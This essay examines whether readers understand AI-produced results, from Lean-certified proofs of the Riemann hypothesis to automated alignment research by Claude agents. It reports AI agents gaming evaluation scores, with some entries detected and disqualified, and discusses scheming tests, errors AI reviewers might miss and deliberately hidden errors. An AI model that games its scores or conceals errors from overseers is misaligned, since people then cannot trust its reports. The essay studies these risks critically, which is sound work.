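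### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small part of the software, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from basic axioms by the rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times). The check is the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so although a language model may produce thousands of flawed arguments, Lean will reject them.

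The proof checker Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement as written. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what readers think it means. For example, in Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Lean therefore accepts a proof that a − b is never negative. The proof is valid, but someone who reads the statement as a claim about ordinary subtraction will believe something false.

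People also have to check that the code doesn't assume what it is meant to prove. In 2025, someone who had posted a supposed Lean formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis admitted in the Lean community's chat that they hadn't fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs. They posted a rebuilt version and said it compiled cleanly, with no extra axioms or placeholders, but mathematicians still treated the problem as open.

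The 2026 proof was easier to judge because a reliable formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis already existed. Loeffler and Stoll wrote it for Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the new code proved the Mathlib statement and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities then certified both the statement and the proof.

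### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, in about six weeks. He published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no ordinary paper.

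*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from the note, in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards a situation that resembled a simpler problem. Claude then moved ahead of him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He had a large gap in his understanding but knew it, so at least about these parts he had no illusion of understanding. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, judged the proof very likely correct but wrote that no human understood it yet.

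Over the next two weeks, people tried to make the proof readable, mostly with AI's help:

| Date | Version | Length | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Original Lean code | 17.4 million lines | Alpöge with Claude |
| 22 November | Incomplete written account | 265 pages | Michael Rubinstein with Claude, Codex and Gemini |
| 25 November | More readable Lean code | about 300,000 lines | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic with Claude |
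| 25 November | Compact Lean code | 76,000 lines | The same team |
| 2 December | Note on the core of the argument | 6 pages | Olga Holtz |

According to Techno-Science's *Hipótese de Riemann* (2026), Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, began writing up the ideas, then also checked the compact code when it came out. Several intermediate results in his account still lacked a readable proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which nobody had yet fully reviewed without AI. In Zagreb, a team led by Siniša Slijepčević turned the code into an article within days. He told srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that this took a lot of AI and "some understanding" of the relevant mathematics. Holtz, a professor at Berkeley, drew on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein and left out most of the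 computational detail, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

Holtz and Rubinstein are the most likely to understand the central argument, since they had to decide what to keep and how to explain it. The people who produced a thousand pages with AI may understand much less of their own text. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't solve this problem, because Lean certifies only the code, not any prose about it. An AI-written account could describe a step wrongly, or justify it with a reason the proof doesn't use, and the theorem would still be true. Readers who know the theorem is certain may trust the account too much.

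Even a correct account can leave readers with an illusion of understanding. Root.cz's summary of Rubinstein's 15-step explanation describes one of the central ideas, which is to construct mathematical objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. The same kind of conflict arises with whole numbers, since no positive whole number below 1,000 is divisible by 1,000. A reader who follows this may feel they have some idea why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they couldn't say what the objects are or how their size relates to the zeta function.

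In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found a function that shares the zeta function's main symmetry but has zeros off the line. If Alpöge and Claude's argument worked for that function too, it would prove something false. Some step must therefore use a property that the zeta function has and the other function lacks, and someone who understands the proof should be able to identify that step. Asking which step it is resembles the failure-mode questions in the greCAPTCHA exam, and nobody can answer it by checking that the code compiles.

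### The invariant subspace problem in five pages

Claude's next famous result was short enough to read in an afternoon. It concerned a question mathematicians had asked for decades, whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space must have a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. Here, an operator is a rule that turns each vector in an infinite-dimensional space into another vector, and a Hilbert space is a kind of space with well-behaved lengths and angles. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator never moves anything out of.

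On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), the paper is five pages long and a formal version passed a machine check. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which starts with finite-dimensional spaces and operators that turn every vector into zero when applied enough times. The construction then joins these into larger and larger systems, adding small disturbances that make it possible to pass to an operator on an infinite-dimensional space.

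The formal statement of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem needed careful checking, because by the 1980s mathematicians had already found counterexamples on some Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. Code that proved the claim for some Banach space would also have compiled, but it would have proved nothing new. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced the definitions in the code and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The audit also ran the proof through three kernels.

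According to the same audit, researchers at Anthropic, the company that made the model, read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. Journal review was still pending on 6 December. Outsiders can rely on the Lean check for the truth of the theorem, but they have to take the researchers' word that they followed the argument.

Following each step of a short proof is also different from knowing why the construction works. Mathematicians have known since 1954 that every compact operator on such a space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. An operator on a Hilbert space is compact if operators with finite-dimensional output can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Claude's operator is built up from finite-dimensional pieces, so a reader who understands the construction should be able to say why the final operator isn't compact, but someone could verify all five pages line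 by line without ever considering that question.

The shorter proof is much easier to understand, but it may also produce more illusions of understanding. A mathematician who has spent an afternoon on its five pages without finding a gap could easily believe they had understood it, while hardly anyone could believe that after scrolling through 17 million lines of code.

### Does a simpler proof show understanding?

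The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, the logic problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a list so that a set of short conditions all hold. The hypothesis was that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a faster algorithm and a machine-checked Lean proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

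Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* argues that shortening a proof requires understanding it. Its example is OpenAI's 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks after the release, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarised the argument in half a page. To do that, a mathematician has to know which ideas are essential to the argument and which are routine.

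A formal proof can get shorter without anyone understanding it. A program could delete a passage, check whether the rest still compiles, and restore the passage if it doesn't. After enough attempts, the proof would be much shorter, but nobody would have learned why it works. Alpöge admitted that his code was "full of garbage", so some of the reduction from 17 million lines to 76,000 may have come from deleting unnecessary code in this way. Claude also helped with the reduction, so it is hard to know how much Sernau and his colleagues learned from it.

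A new proof by familiar methods is better evidence. In August 2026, Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, used Claude to show that more than two-thirds of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, up from just over five-twelfths. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gives a new proof of a bound of this kind based on two older papers, and asks whether mathematicians could have combined those papers' methods 26 years before Claude. To find such a route, someone has to recognise what the AI's argument has in common with earlier work, which deleting unused lines would never reveal.

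The simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis probably do show that some people understood the algorithm, especially as they appeared so soon. One way to test this would be to ask those people what stops the method from solving 3-SAT in polynomial time, since such a solution would settle the open question of P versus NP. Simplifying a proof shows at most that the person who simplified it understands the argument. People who read the simpler version and find it easy may think they understand it when they don't, as with any fluent explanation.

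### Understanding as the goal

In September 2026, before these three results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems. They argued that the real goal is understanding, that solving problems is only a proxy for it, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

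In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had said that mathematicians value a problem like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that solving it would require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. A person who solves such a problem has the new idea, whereas a certified proof by an AI may contain an idea that people still have to find. The Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh had also warned, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding.

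William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not just how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. He thought the controversy over their proof came from people's desire for a proof they could understand and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

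Thurston also described how, early in his career, he proved theorem after theorem about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. There was still plenty to discover, but the way he wrote up his results made it hard for others to learn how he thought. When he later worked on three-dimensional geometry, he put more effort into helping people learn the ideas, and he believed this did more for the subject.

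Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released a proof he couldn't explain. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago teaches his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

In this case, what happened supports Calegari's view. Within two weeks, other people had shortened the code, explained the main argument and published a six-page note. They could not have done this if Alpöge had kept the proof until he mastered it. But this was the most famous problem in mathematics, and there may not be enough willing experts to do the same for each of the hundreds of results that OpenAI had released on a single day in October. Thurston's experience suggests that a field can lose people when results arrive faster than explanations.

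### Using a theorem without understanding its proof

Others can reasonably reply that people use theorems they don't understand all the time, including engineers and mathematicians who cite results from distant fields. Before 2026, mathematicians had written a large body of work that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. The results in that work that need only the cases now proved became established on the day of the proof, whether or not anyone could follow it.

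Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers in 1976, and Eric Bach later gave it a precise limit. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every odd number n that isn't prime, the test will detect this using some whole number below 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, a computer needs to try at most about 106,000 candidates. If the number passes every trial, it is prime. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised hypothesis, so a programmer can now rely on the test without knowing anything about the zeta function.

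The programmer can safely use the theorem without understanding its proof, as long as they understand the statement, which specifies exactly what the theorem guarantees. For such uses, a certified proof may even be safer than an expert's understanding, since experts make mistakes about work they know well. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of one of his proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to check it.

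A checked proof isn't enough when someone wants to know more than the theorem states. Many researchers had proved results of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then this problem has no fast algorithm." Those results are still valid, but their condition is now known to be false, so they no longer give any reason to think the problem is hard, and they don't show that it is easy either. To find out whether the new method also speeds up that problem, a researcher would usually need to understand how it works on 3-SAT. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis, telling WIRED's Japanese edition that if people understand the proof, they may be able to build new mathematics on it.

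### Findings with no formal statement

Most research has no tool like Lean to check its results. In medicine or materials science, as Hindustan Times notes, software can't certify an answer that nobody can explain. The same is true of most alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Its findings are mostly empirical, such as how often a method catches a model lying, or conceptual, such as what should count as a lie.

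Lean could confirm that 95 lies caught out of 100 is 95%. It could also check a proof that a lie detector works whenever a model's internal activity has certain properties. But it couldn't confirm that a real model has those properties, that the 100 examples were really lies, or that the next model will behave the same way. Those claims need experimental evidence, and people have to understand how the experiments worked to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

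## Could readers of an AI-written alignment paper tell whether they understand its result?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by having people read an AI-written alignment paper, predict their score on questions about it, and then answer them. The closest research is on experts' judgments of alignment work done by AI agents, and it gives some reason to doubt those judgments.

The AI agent's personality paper in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations addressed a question from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It had no figures in the main text, while the researchers' own paper had 15. The reviewer found the agent's paper hard to follow, but nobody tested what the reviewer had understood.

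In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes cases where researchers misjudged AI agents' work on research tasks. In these runs, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred short reports. A researcher who knew one of the tasks well concluded that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But when the team questioned the agents during the run, their answers showed that some had spent part of their time gaming the score. In another case, the researcher dismissed a run as worthless and missed some real work in it.

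The reports were hard to read. One title began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The team suspects that researchers who already have an idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. The team picked these few cases as illustrations, and they concern whole runs, not single results. But the first researcher had the background to follow the work and still misunderstood part of it.

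### A score of 0.97

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments largely by itself. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine such agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, that far outperformed two people on an alignment problem. People wrote the report, so it isn't an AI-written explanation, but it is still a useful test case because its readers have to understand methods that the agents devised.

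The problem is how to train a strong AI model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Here, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak teacher, a small model, labelled thousands of pairs, many of them wrongly, and the strong student learned from those labels. If the student merely copied its teacher, it would also copy the mistakes, so the aim is a training method that makes the student better than its teacher. Wen and colleagues use this as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

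They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. In an invented example where the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, the gap is 20 points, and the published scores would work out as follows.

| | Accuracy (invented) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
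| Weak teacher | 60% | 0 |
| Student, human researchers' best method | 64.6% | 0.23 |
| Student, agents' best method | 79.4% | 0.97 |
| Ceiling | 80% | 1 |

The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and cost about $18,000.

In this example, the student still gets one answer in five wrong despite a PGR of 0.97, which readers can easily misread as 97% accuracy. The score also doesn't show the size of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. If the teacher had scored 60% and the ceiling had been 62%, a PGR of 0.97 would have meant an improvement of less than two points.

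### What a reader needs besides the score

Someone who can define PGR and repeat both scores doesn't yet know how the agents' methods work. The report outlines five of these methods, which scored from 0.62 to 0.93, so even a careful reader wouldn't learn from the outlines how the agents reached 0.97.

To understand the method that scored 0.78, for example, a reader has to follow several steps. Before any training, the method prompts the strong model to say which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, such as those where the teacher is confident. Next, it combines the teacher's label and the strong model's answers into a corrected label using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method uses the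 student's predictions to correct them again.

Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right on 70% of such examples, but the strong model gives B an 80% chance of being better. The odds that A is better are then (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.58, which is a probability of 37%. The student learns that B is probably better, despite the teacher's label. If the strong model instead gave each reply a 50% chance, the probability for A would stay at 70%, and the method would correct nothing.

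A reader who has followed this can predict that the method will fail wherever the strong model has no useful preferences of its own. This apparently happened when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They explain that the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels, and they suspect that a better way of asking the model might have worked.

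Results on other tasks were also mixed. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers but 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

Readers also need to know whether the agents gamed the score. Some agents found ways to raise it without solving the problem, but Anthropic detected and disqualified those entries.

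A summary can get such details wrong without giving readers any reason to suspect it. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own short account, reports that the agents' "most effective method" failed on Claude Sonnet 4. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method made no significant difference there. But according to the full report, the researchers tried the method that scored 0.78. If that is right, nobody has published a production test of the method that scored 0.97. A reader of either short account would probably believe that the best method had failed in production, and would feel they had understood an important limitation of the research.

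### When a method works but nobody can follow it

Wen and colleagues warn that agents like these could produce "alien science", ideas that people would not have considered. Such ideas could broaden research, but people would still have to verify them. For now, they write, the agents' ideas remain understandable, and checking them takes far less time than inventing them would. They expect harder ideas to appear if developers reward agents only for results. Science would then amount to hill-climbing, raising a score step by step whether or not anyone understands why it rises.

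They already describe one method, overlap density, as alien. It trains the student on only half of the examples, mainly those whose labels fit how the strong model already groups similar examples. A label is more likely to be right if most of the example's neighbours in the model's internal space share it. "Alien" here means unexpected rather than incomprehensible, since a few sentences can explain the idea.

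The remark about checking time is reassuring only if the checks were good. A reader might check an idea quickly because it is simple, or because it looks simple and they stop too early. Wen and colleagues did not test their own understanding, for example by predicting each method's score on code before they ran it. Their measurements of complexity are better evidence. The agents' methods grew more complicated at first, but later scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same, so high scores didn't require ever more complicated methods, at least on this problem.

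As a remedy, they suggest training agents to make their work legible. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the researchers, had tried this with school maths in the prover-verifier game. It is unclear how well this training would work for research, or whether readers would understand more.

### The 1,601 mini-papers

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to behave better on public tests of each failure. The score was again the fraction of a gap closed, but the ceiling was now a perfect test score instead of what the model could achieve with ideal training. "Gap closed" therefore means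 something different in the two experiments.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers tried on larger models also worked there. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version.

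The agents in this experiment did write for people. Before training each model, an agent had to write a mini-paper explaining its method and why it should work. Another AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if the two differed in any important way or if it left out something a reader would need. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the result, so it could not invent a theory to fit. These rules make the papers more trustworthy than most AI-written explanations. But a complete and accurate description can still be hard to understand, and Chen and colleagues' main text reports no test with human readers.

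Two mini-papers on deception, one for the best human idea and one for the best AI method, rest on the same basic idea. The human one describes training a model to "answer a pressured request the same way it answers the plain request". The AI one presents a "truth-value-gated consistency adapter for pressure-invariant honesty". The comparison isn't clean, because the human participants could use AI to write up their ideas, but it does show how much wording can obscure an idea.

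The AI method's main addition can be explained in plain words. The agent paired each false statement with a true one in otherwise identical text, and trained the model to correct the first and accept the second. A model trained only on examples in which someone pushes a falsehood may learn to contradict everything people add to a question. With the pairs, it can get both right only by paying attention to which statement is true. Readers who had struggled through the original abstract could test their understanding by asking what would go wrong without the true statements.

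The agents produced 1,601 of these papers. Reading them all at half an hour each would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. In practice, people will read the highest-scoring ones, and many will read only a summary of those.

Such readers could miss that a comparison is uneven, as one in Anthropic's summary is. A caption compares the 85% of the deception gap that automated researchers closed with the 20% that human researchers closed. The 85% is for the agents' best method, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Elsewhere, Anthropic writes that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead. The agents also had around 150 scored attempts to choose from, whereas the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

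The other statement is that the agents improved safety "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues checked this with three tests, and rejected a method only if the trained model did clearly worse on one of them. They write that the check rules out a collapse but not a decline, and explain in an appendix that it would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because some of the methods started from the same model, but the pattern still suggests a real decline.

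Even the title affects what a reader concludes. The research also appeared under the title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which omits "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers can already measure.

### Four questions about the April result

Payan and colleagues' exam for authors uses four types of question, and each type can be applied to the April experiment.

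| Type | Question | Could a reader answer it from a summary alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Was the agents' best score on the chat task 0.78, 0.94 or 0.97? | Yes |
| Unstated rationale | Why is the ceiling the strong model trained on correct labels, and not 100% accuracy? | Only by working out the reason |
| Background knowledge | What is a held-out test set, and why does it matter that the agents could submit answers to it as often as they liked? | Only with knowledge from elsewhere |
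| Failure mode | What would the 0.78 method do if the teacher and the strong model both wrongly preferred longer replies? | No, unless the summary explains the method |

A good answer to the rationale question is that even perfect labels wouldn't make a small model perfect. If the researchers had measured against 100%, they would have blamed the teaching for mistakes that come from the model's own limits.

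A held-out test set is a set of examples that researchers keep out of training to see whether a method works on new cases. Someone who can submit many attempts and keep the best one partly selects for luck, so the best score tends to be too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the report, so they also tried two of the methods on other tasks.

The failure-mode question is the hardest, and the report doesn't discuss it. The method treats the strong model's opinion and the teacher's label as independent evidence. Suppose again that the teacher is right 70% of the time, and that the strong model gives the longer reply an 80% chance of being better. If the teacher also prefers the longer reply, the odds that it is better are (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 9.3 to 1, so the method gives it a 90% chance. But if both prefer the reply only because it is long, their agreement adds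 no information and the 90% figure is unjustified. The same could happen if people and the AI they supervise shared a bias, such as a liking for confident answers, so the failure-mode question is a natural one to ask about any use of the method in alignment.

Someone who had read only a summary would probably realise they couldn't answer the last question once somebody asked it. Until then, nothing would prompt them to think of it, and their success with the scores and definitions would suggest that they understood the result.

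### Checking results on fresh tests

Whether readers can tell if they understand a result may matter less than it seems, because people can check whether a training method works by applying it to new data and measuring the outcome, even if they can't explain it. Chen and colleagues make this argument for failures that researchers can already measure and can test fixes for with a benchmark rather than a person's judgement. Many people likewise take medicines because tests show they work, without being able to explain how.

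The April experiment partly supports this view. The trials on maths, code and a production model showed the limits of the agents' methods, and a person could have run those trials without following any of the agents' reasoning. A good trial on a particular model is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether to use a method on that model than an explanation of why the method worked on another.

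But someone has to choose the fresh tests, and understanding the method helps them choose well. Some of the agents' methods in April relied on quirks of the maths and code datasets but still passed tests on new questions that the researchers had chosen to be different from the training questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying methods on entirely new datasets. A person who knows that a method depends on the strong model's judgements will test it where those judgements are poor. Otherwise, they may run ten tests in areas where the judgements are all good.

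Unlike a certified theorem, a benchmark result doesn't specify every case it covers, so people have to judge how far it extends beyond the benchmark.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that in alignment this judgement is the hard part. Researchers can't safely give a very powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much they can conclude from the results. Bowkis and colleagues call this a fuzzy task because it has no clear criteria for success, unlike crisp tasks such as proving a theorem or getting code to run. In most sciences, later experiments expose wrong judgements, but in alignment a wrong judgement could go unnoticed until a dangerous system has been released.

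A reader could understand every paper and still be overconfident about what they show together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI isn't scheming, that is, secretly pursuing goals of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of scheming start at even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that no paper contains a mistake of its own, but all ten depend on one assumption about how such models work. If that assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is, the probability is 0.2 × 50% plus 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%, which is a hundred times as high.

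To find this problem, a reader would have to notice what the papers have in common, because questions about individual papers would never reveal it. Noticing this is harder when AI agents with the same training and data produce hundreds of papers.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than errors in human-written research. Training on reviewers' approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss, and some mistakes may be unlike any that people make. In one of their examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested might see the name. Reviewers might not think to check for this because few people would do it.

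These arguments don't measure how serious the problem is. To measure it, Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an AI hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. As with the medical reviewers, asking the second team to estimate what share of the errors it found would also measure overconfidence.

### Research that has no score

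Benchmarks can't evaluate some alignment research, such as work on whether an argument that an AI is safe leaves out an important possibility. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, thinks such conceptual work is harder to evaluate than experiments. Researchers can at least check predictions in an experiment, whereas philosophers can disagree about an argument for centuries.

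Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating an AI's research. People can examine the output by reading the paper and checking its steps, perhaps with help from other AIs. Or they can examine the process by studying how the AI was trained and how it behaves elsewhere, and accept its work if the AI seems reliable. In practice they usually do both. He is unsure how far people can get by examining the output with AI help, and doubts that such help could let average online crowd workers assess new research in string theory.

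The second approach leads readers to trust a source, not to understand a result. That trust may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the work, but it becomes a problem if they read a clear paper from an AI they trust and conclude that they have evaluated the argument themselves.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is more pessimistic. In a 2025 essay, he argued that AI developers are more likely to fail because they accept "slop", research that looks right but isn't, than because an AI sabotages their research. In his view, if the people in charge can't recognise a good solution to a hard alignment problem, they will get an answer from an AI that satisfies them and stop looking.

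The shadow evaluations and the interpretability workshop count slightly against this, since experts there recognised poor work. But much of that work was badly written, and Wentworth's worry is about clearer work on unsolved questions, where readers have no solution to compare it with. Nobody has a good measurement of how often people accept such work, partly because researchers would need to know which of it was wrong.

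To get around this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that experts can judge easily and other people can't, with the experts' verdict as the right answer. Experimenters could also use research that people finished after the AI's training data ended. These tests wouldn't be quite like unsolved problems, but they would show whether readers can tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones, and whether readers know when they can't.

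Carlsmith's view leaves more room for progress, because successfully automating experimental work could help people evaluate conceptual work. For example, an agent that claims an argument about deception is sound could use it to predict how current models behave. Some arguments would fail that test, and those that passed might still be wrong about much more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same gap between benchmark and reality.

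### An explainer with nothing to gain

If approval training teaches AI systems to persuade, one remedy is to build systems that have no reason to persuade anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI", which would answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to work out how likely an answer is, taking into account that several theories might fit.

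Their proposal was mainly a response to the danger of powerful AI agents, not to readers' overconfidence. But it would remove one cause of misleading explanations, which is that a model trained for approval could gain by sounding surer than the evidence allows. A predictor trained with a simple scoring rule would lose by doing this. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true, and the predictor's penalty is the square of its error. If it answers 60%, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² plus 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If it answers 90%, the average rises to 0.33. Bengio and colleagues' method is more elaborate, but it has the same aim of honest uncertainty.

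This should help readers form accurate beliefs. Such a predictor might have given the agents' 0.78 method a 20% chance of improving a production model, and a reader of the April report would then have been less surprised by the outcome. Steyvers and colleagues found that people become less confident in an AI's answer when it expresses doubt.

Knowing a probability doesn't help readers judge how well they understand the reasons behind it, though. Someone can correctly believe that the method has a 20% chance of working without knowing that this depends on the strong model's opinions. Much of the evidence on false feelings of understanding also comes from explainers who had no motive to persuade, such as Carpenter's smooth lecturer. A predictor's explanation could be just as smooth, and readers would have the same trouble telling whether they had mastered the subject or only found the text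 easy to read.

Readers might feel more confident that they understand an explanation if it came from a system that really had no interest in persuading anyone. Such a system would deserve more trust than a chatbot, so readers might check its explanations less. Messeri and Crockett warn that trust can itself inflate people's sense of understanding.

The way people use a predictor could also reintroduce persuasion, even if the predictor was not trained to please readers. Suppose it offers five accurate explanations of a result, and a company shows users whichever one they rate highest. That will tend to be the one that feels best to read. The same could happen if a chatbot trained on approval rewrote the predictor's answers in plainer language.

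The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose may help readers more with its answers than with its explanations. A reader of the April report could list some changes to the experiment, such as a teacher that shares the student's biases or a student with no opinion of its own, and write down how they expect each to affect the score. The predictor could then make its own forecasts. Any large differences would be worth looking into, provided the predictor was good at such questions. Nobody has tried this with readers, who would need to write their answers first because people can easily mistake a forecast they have already seen for one they would have made.
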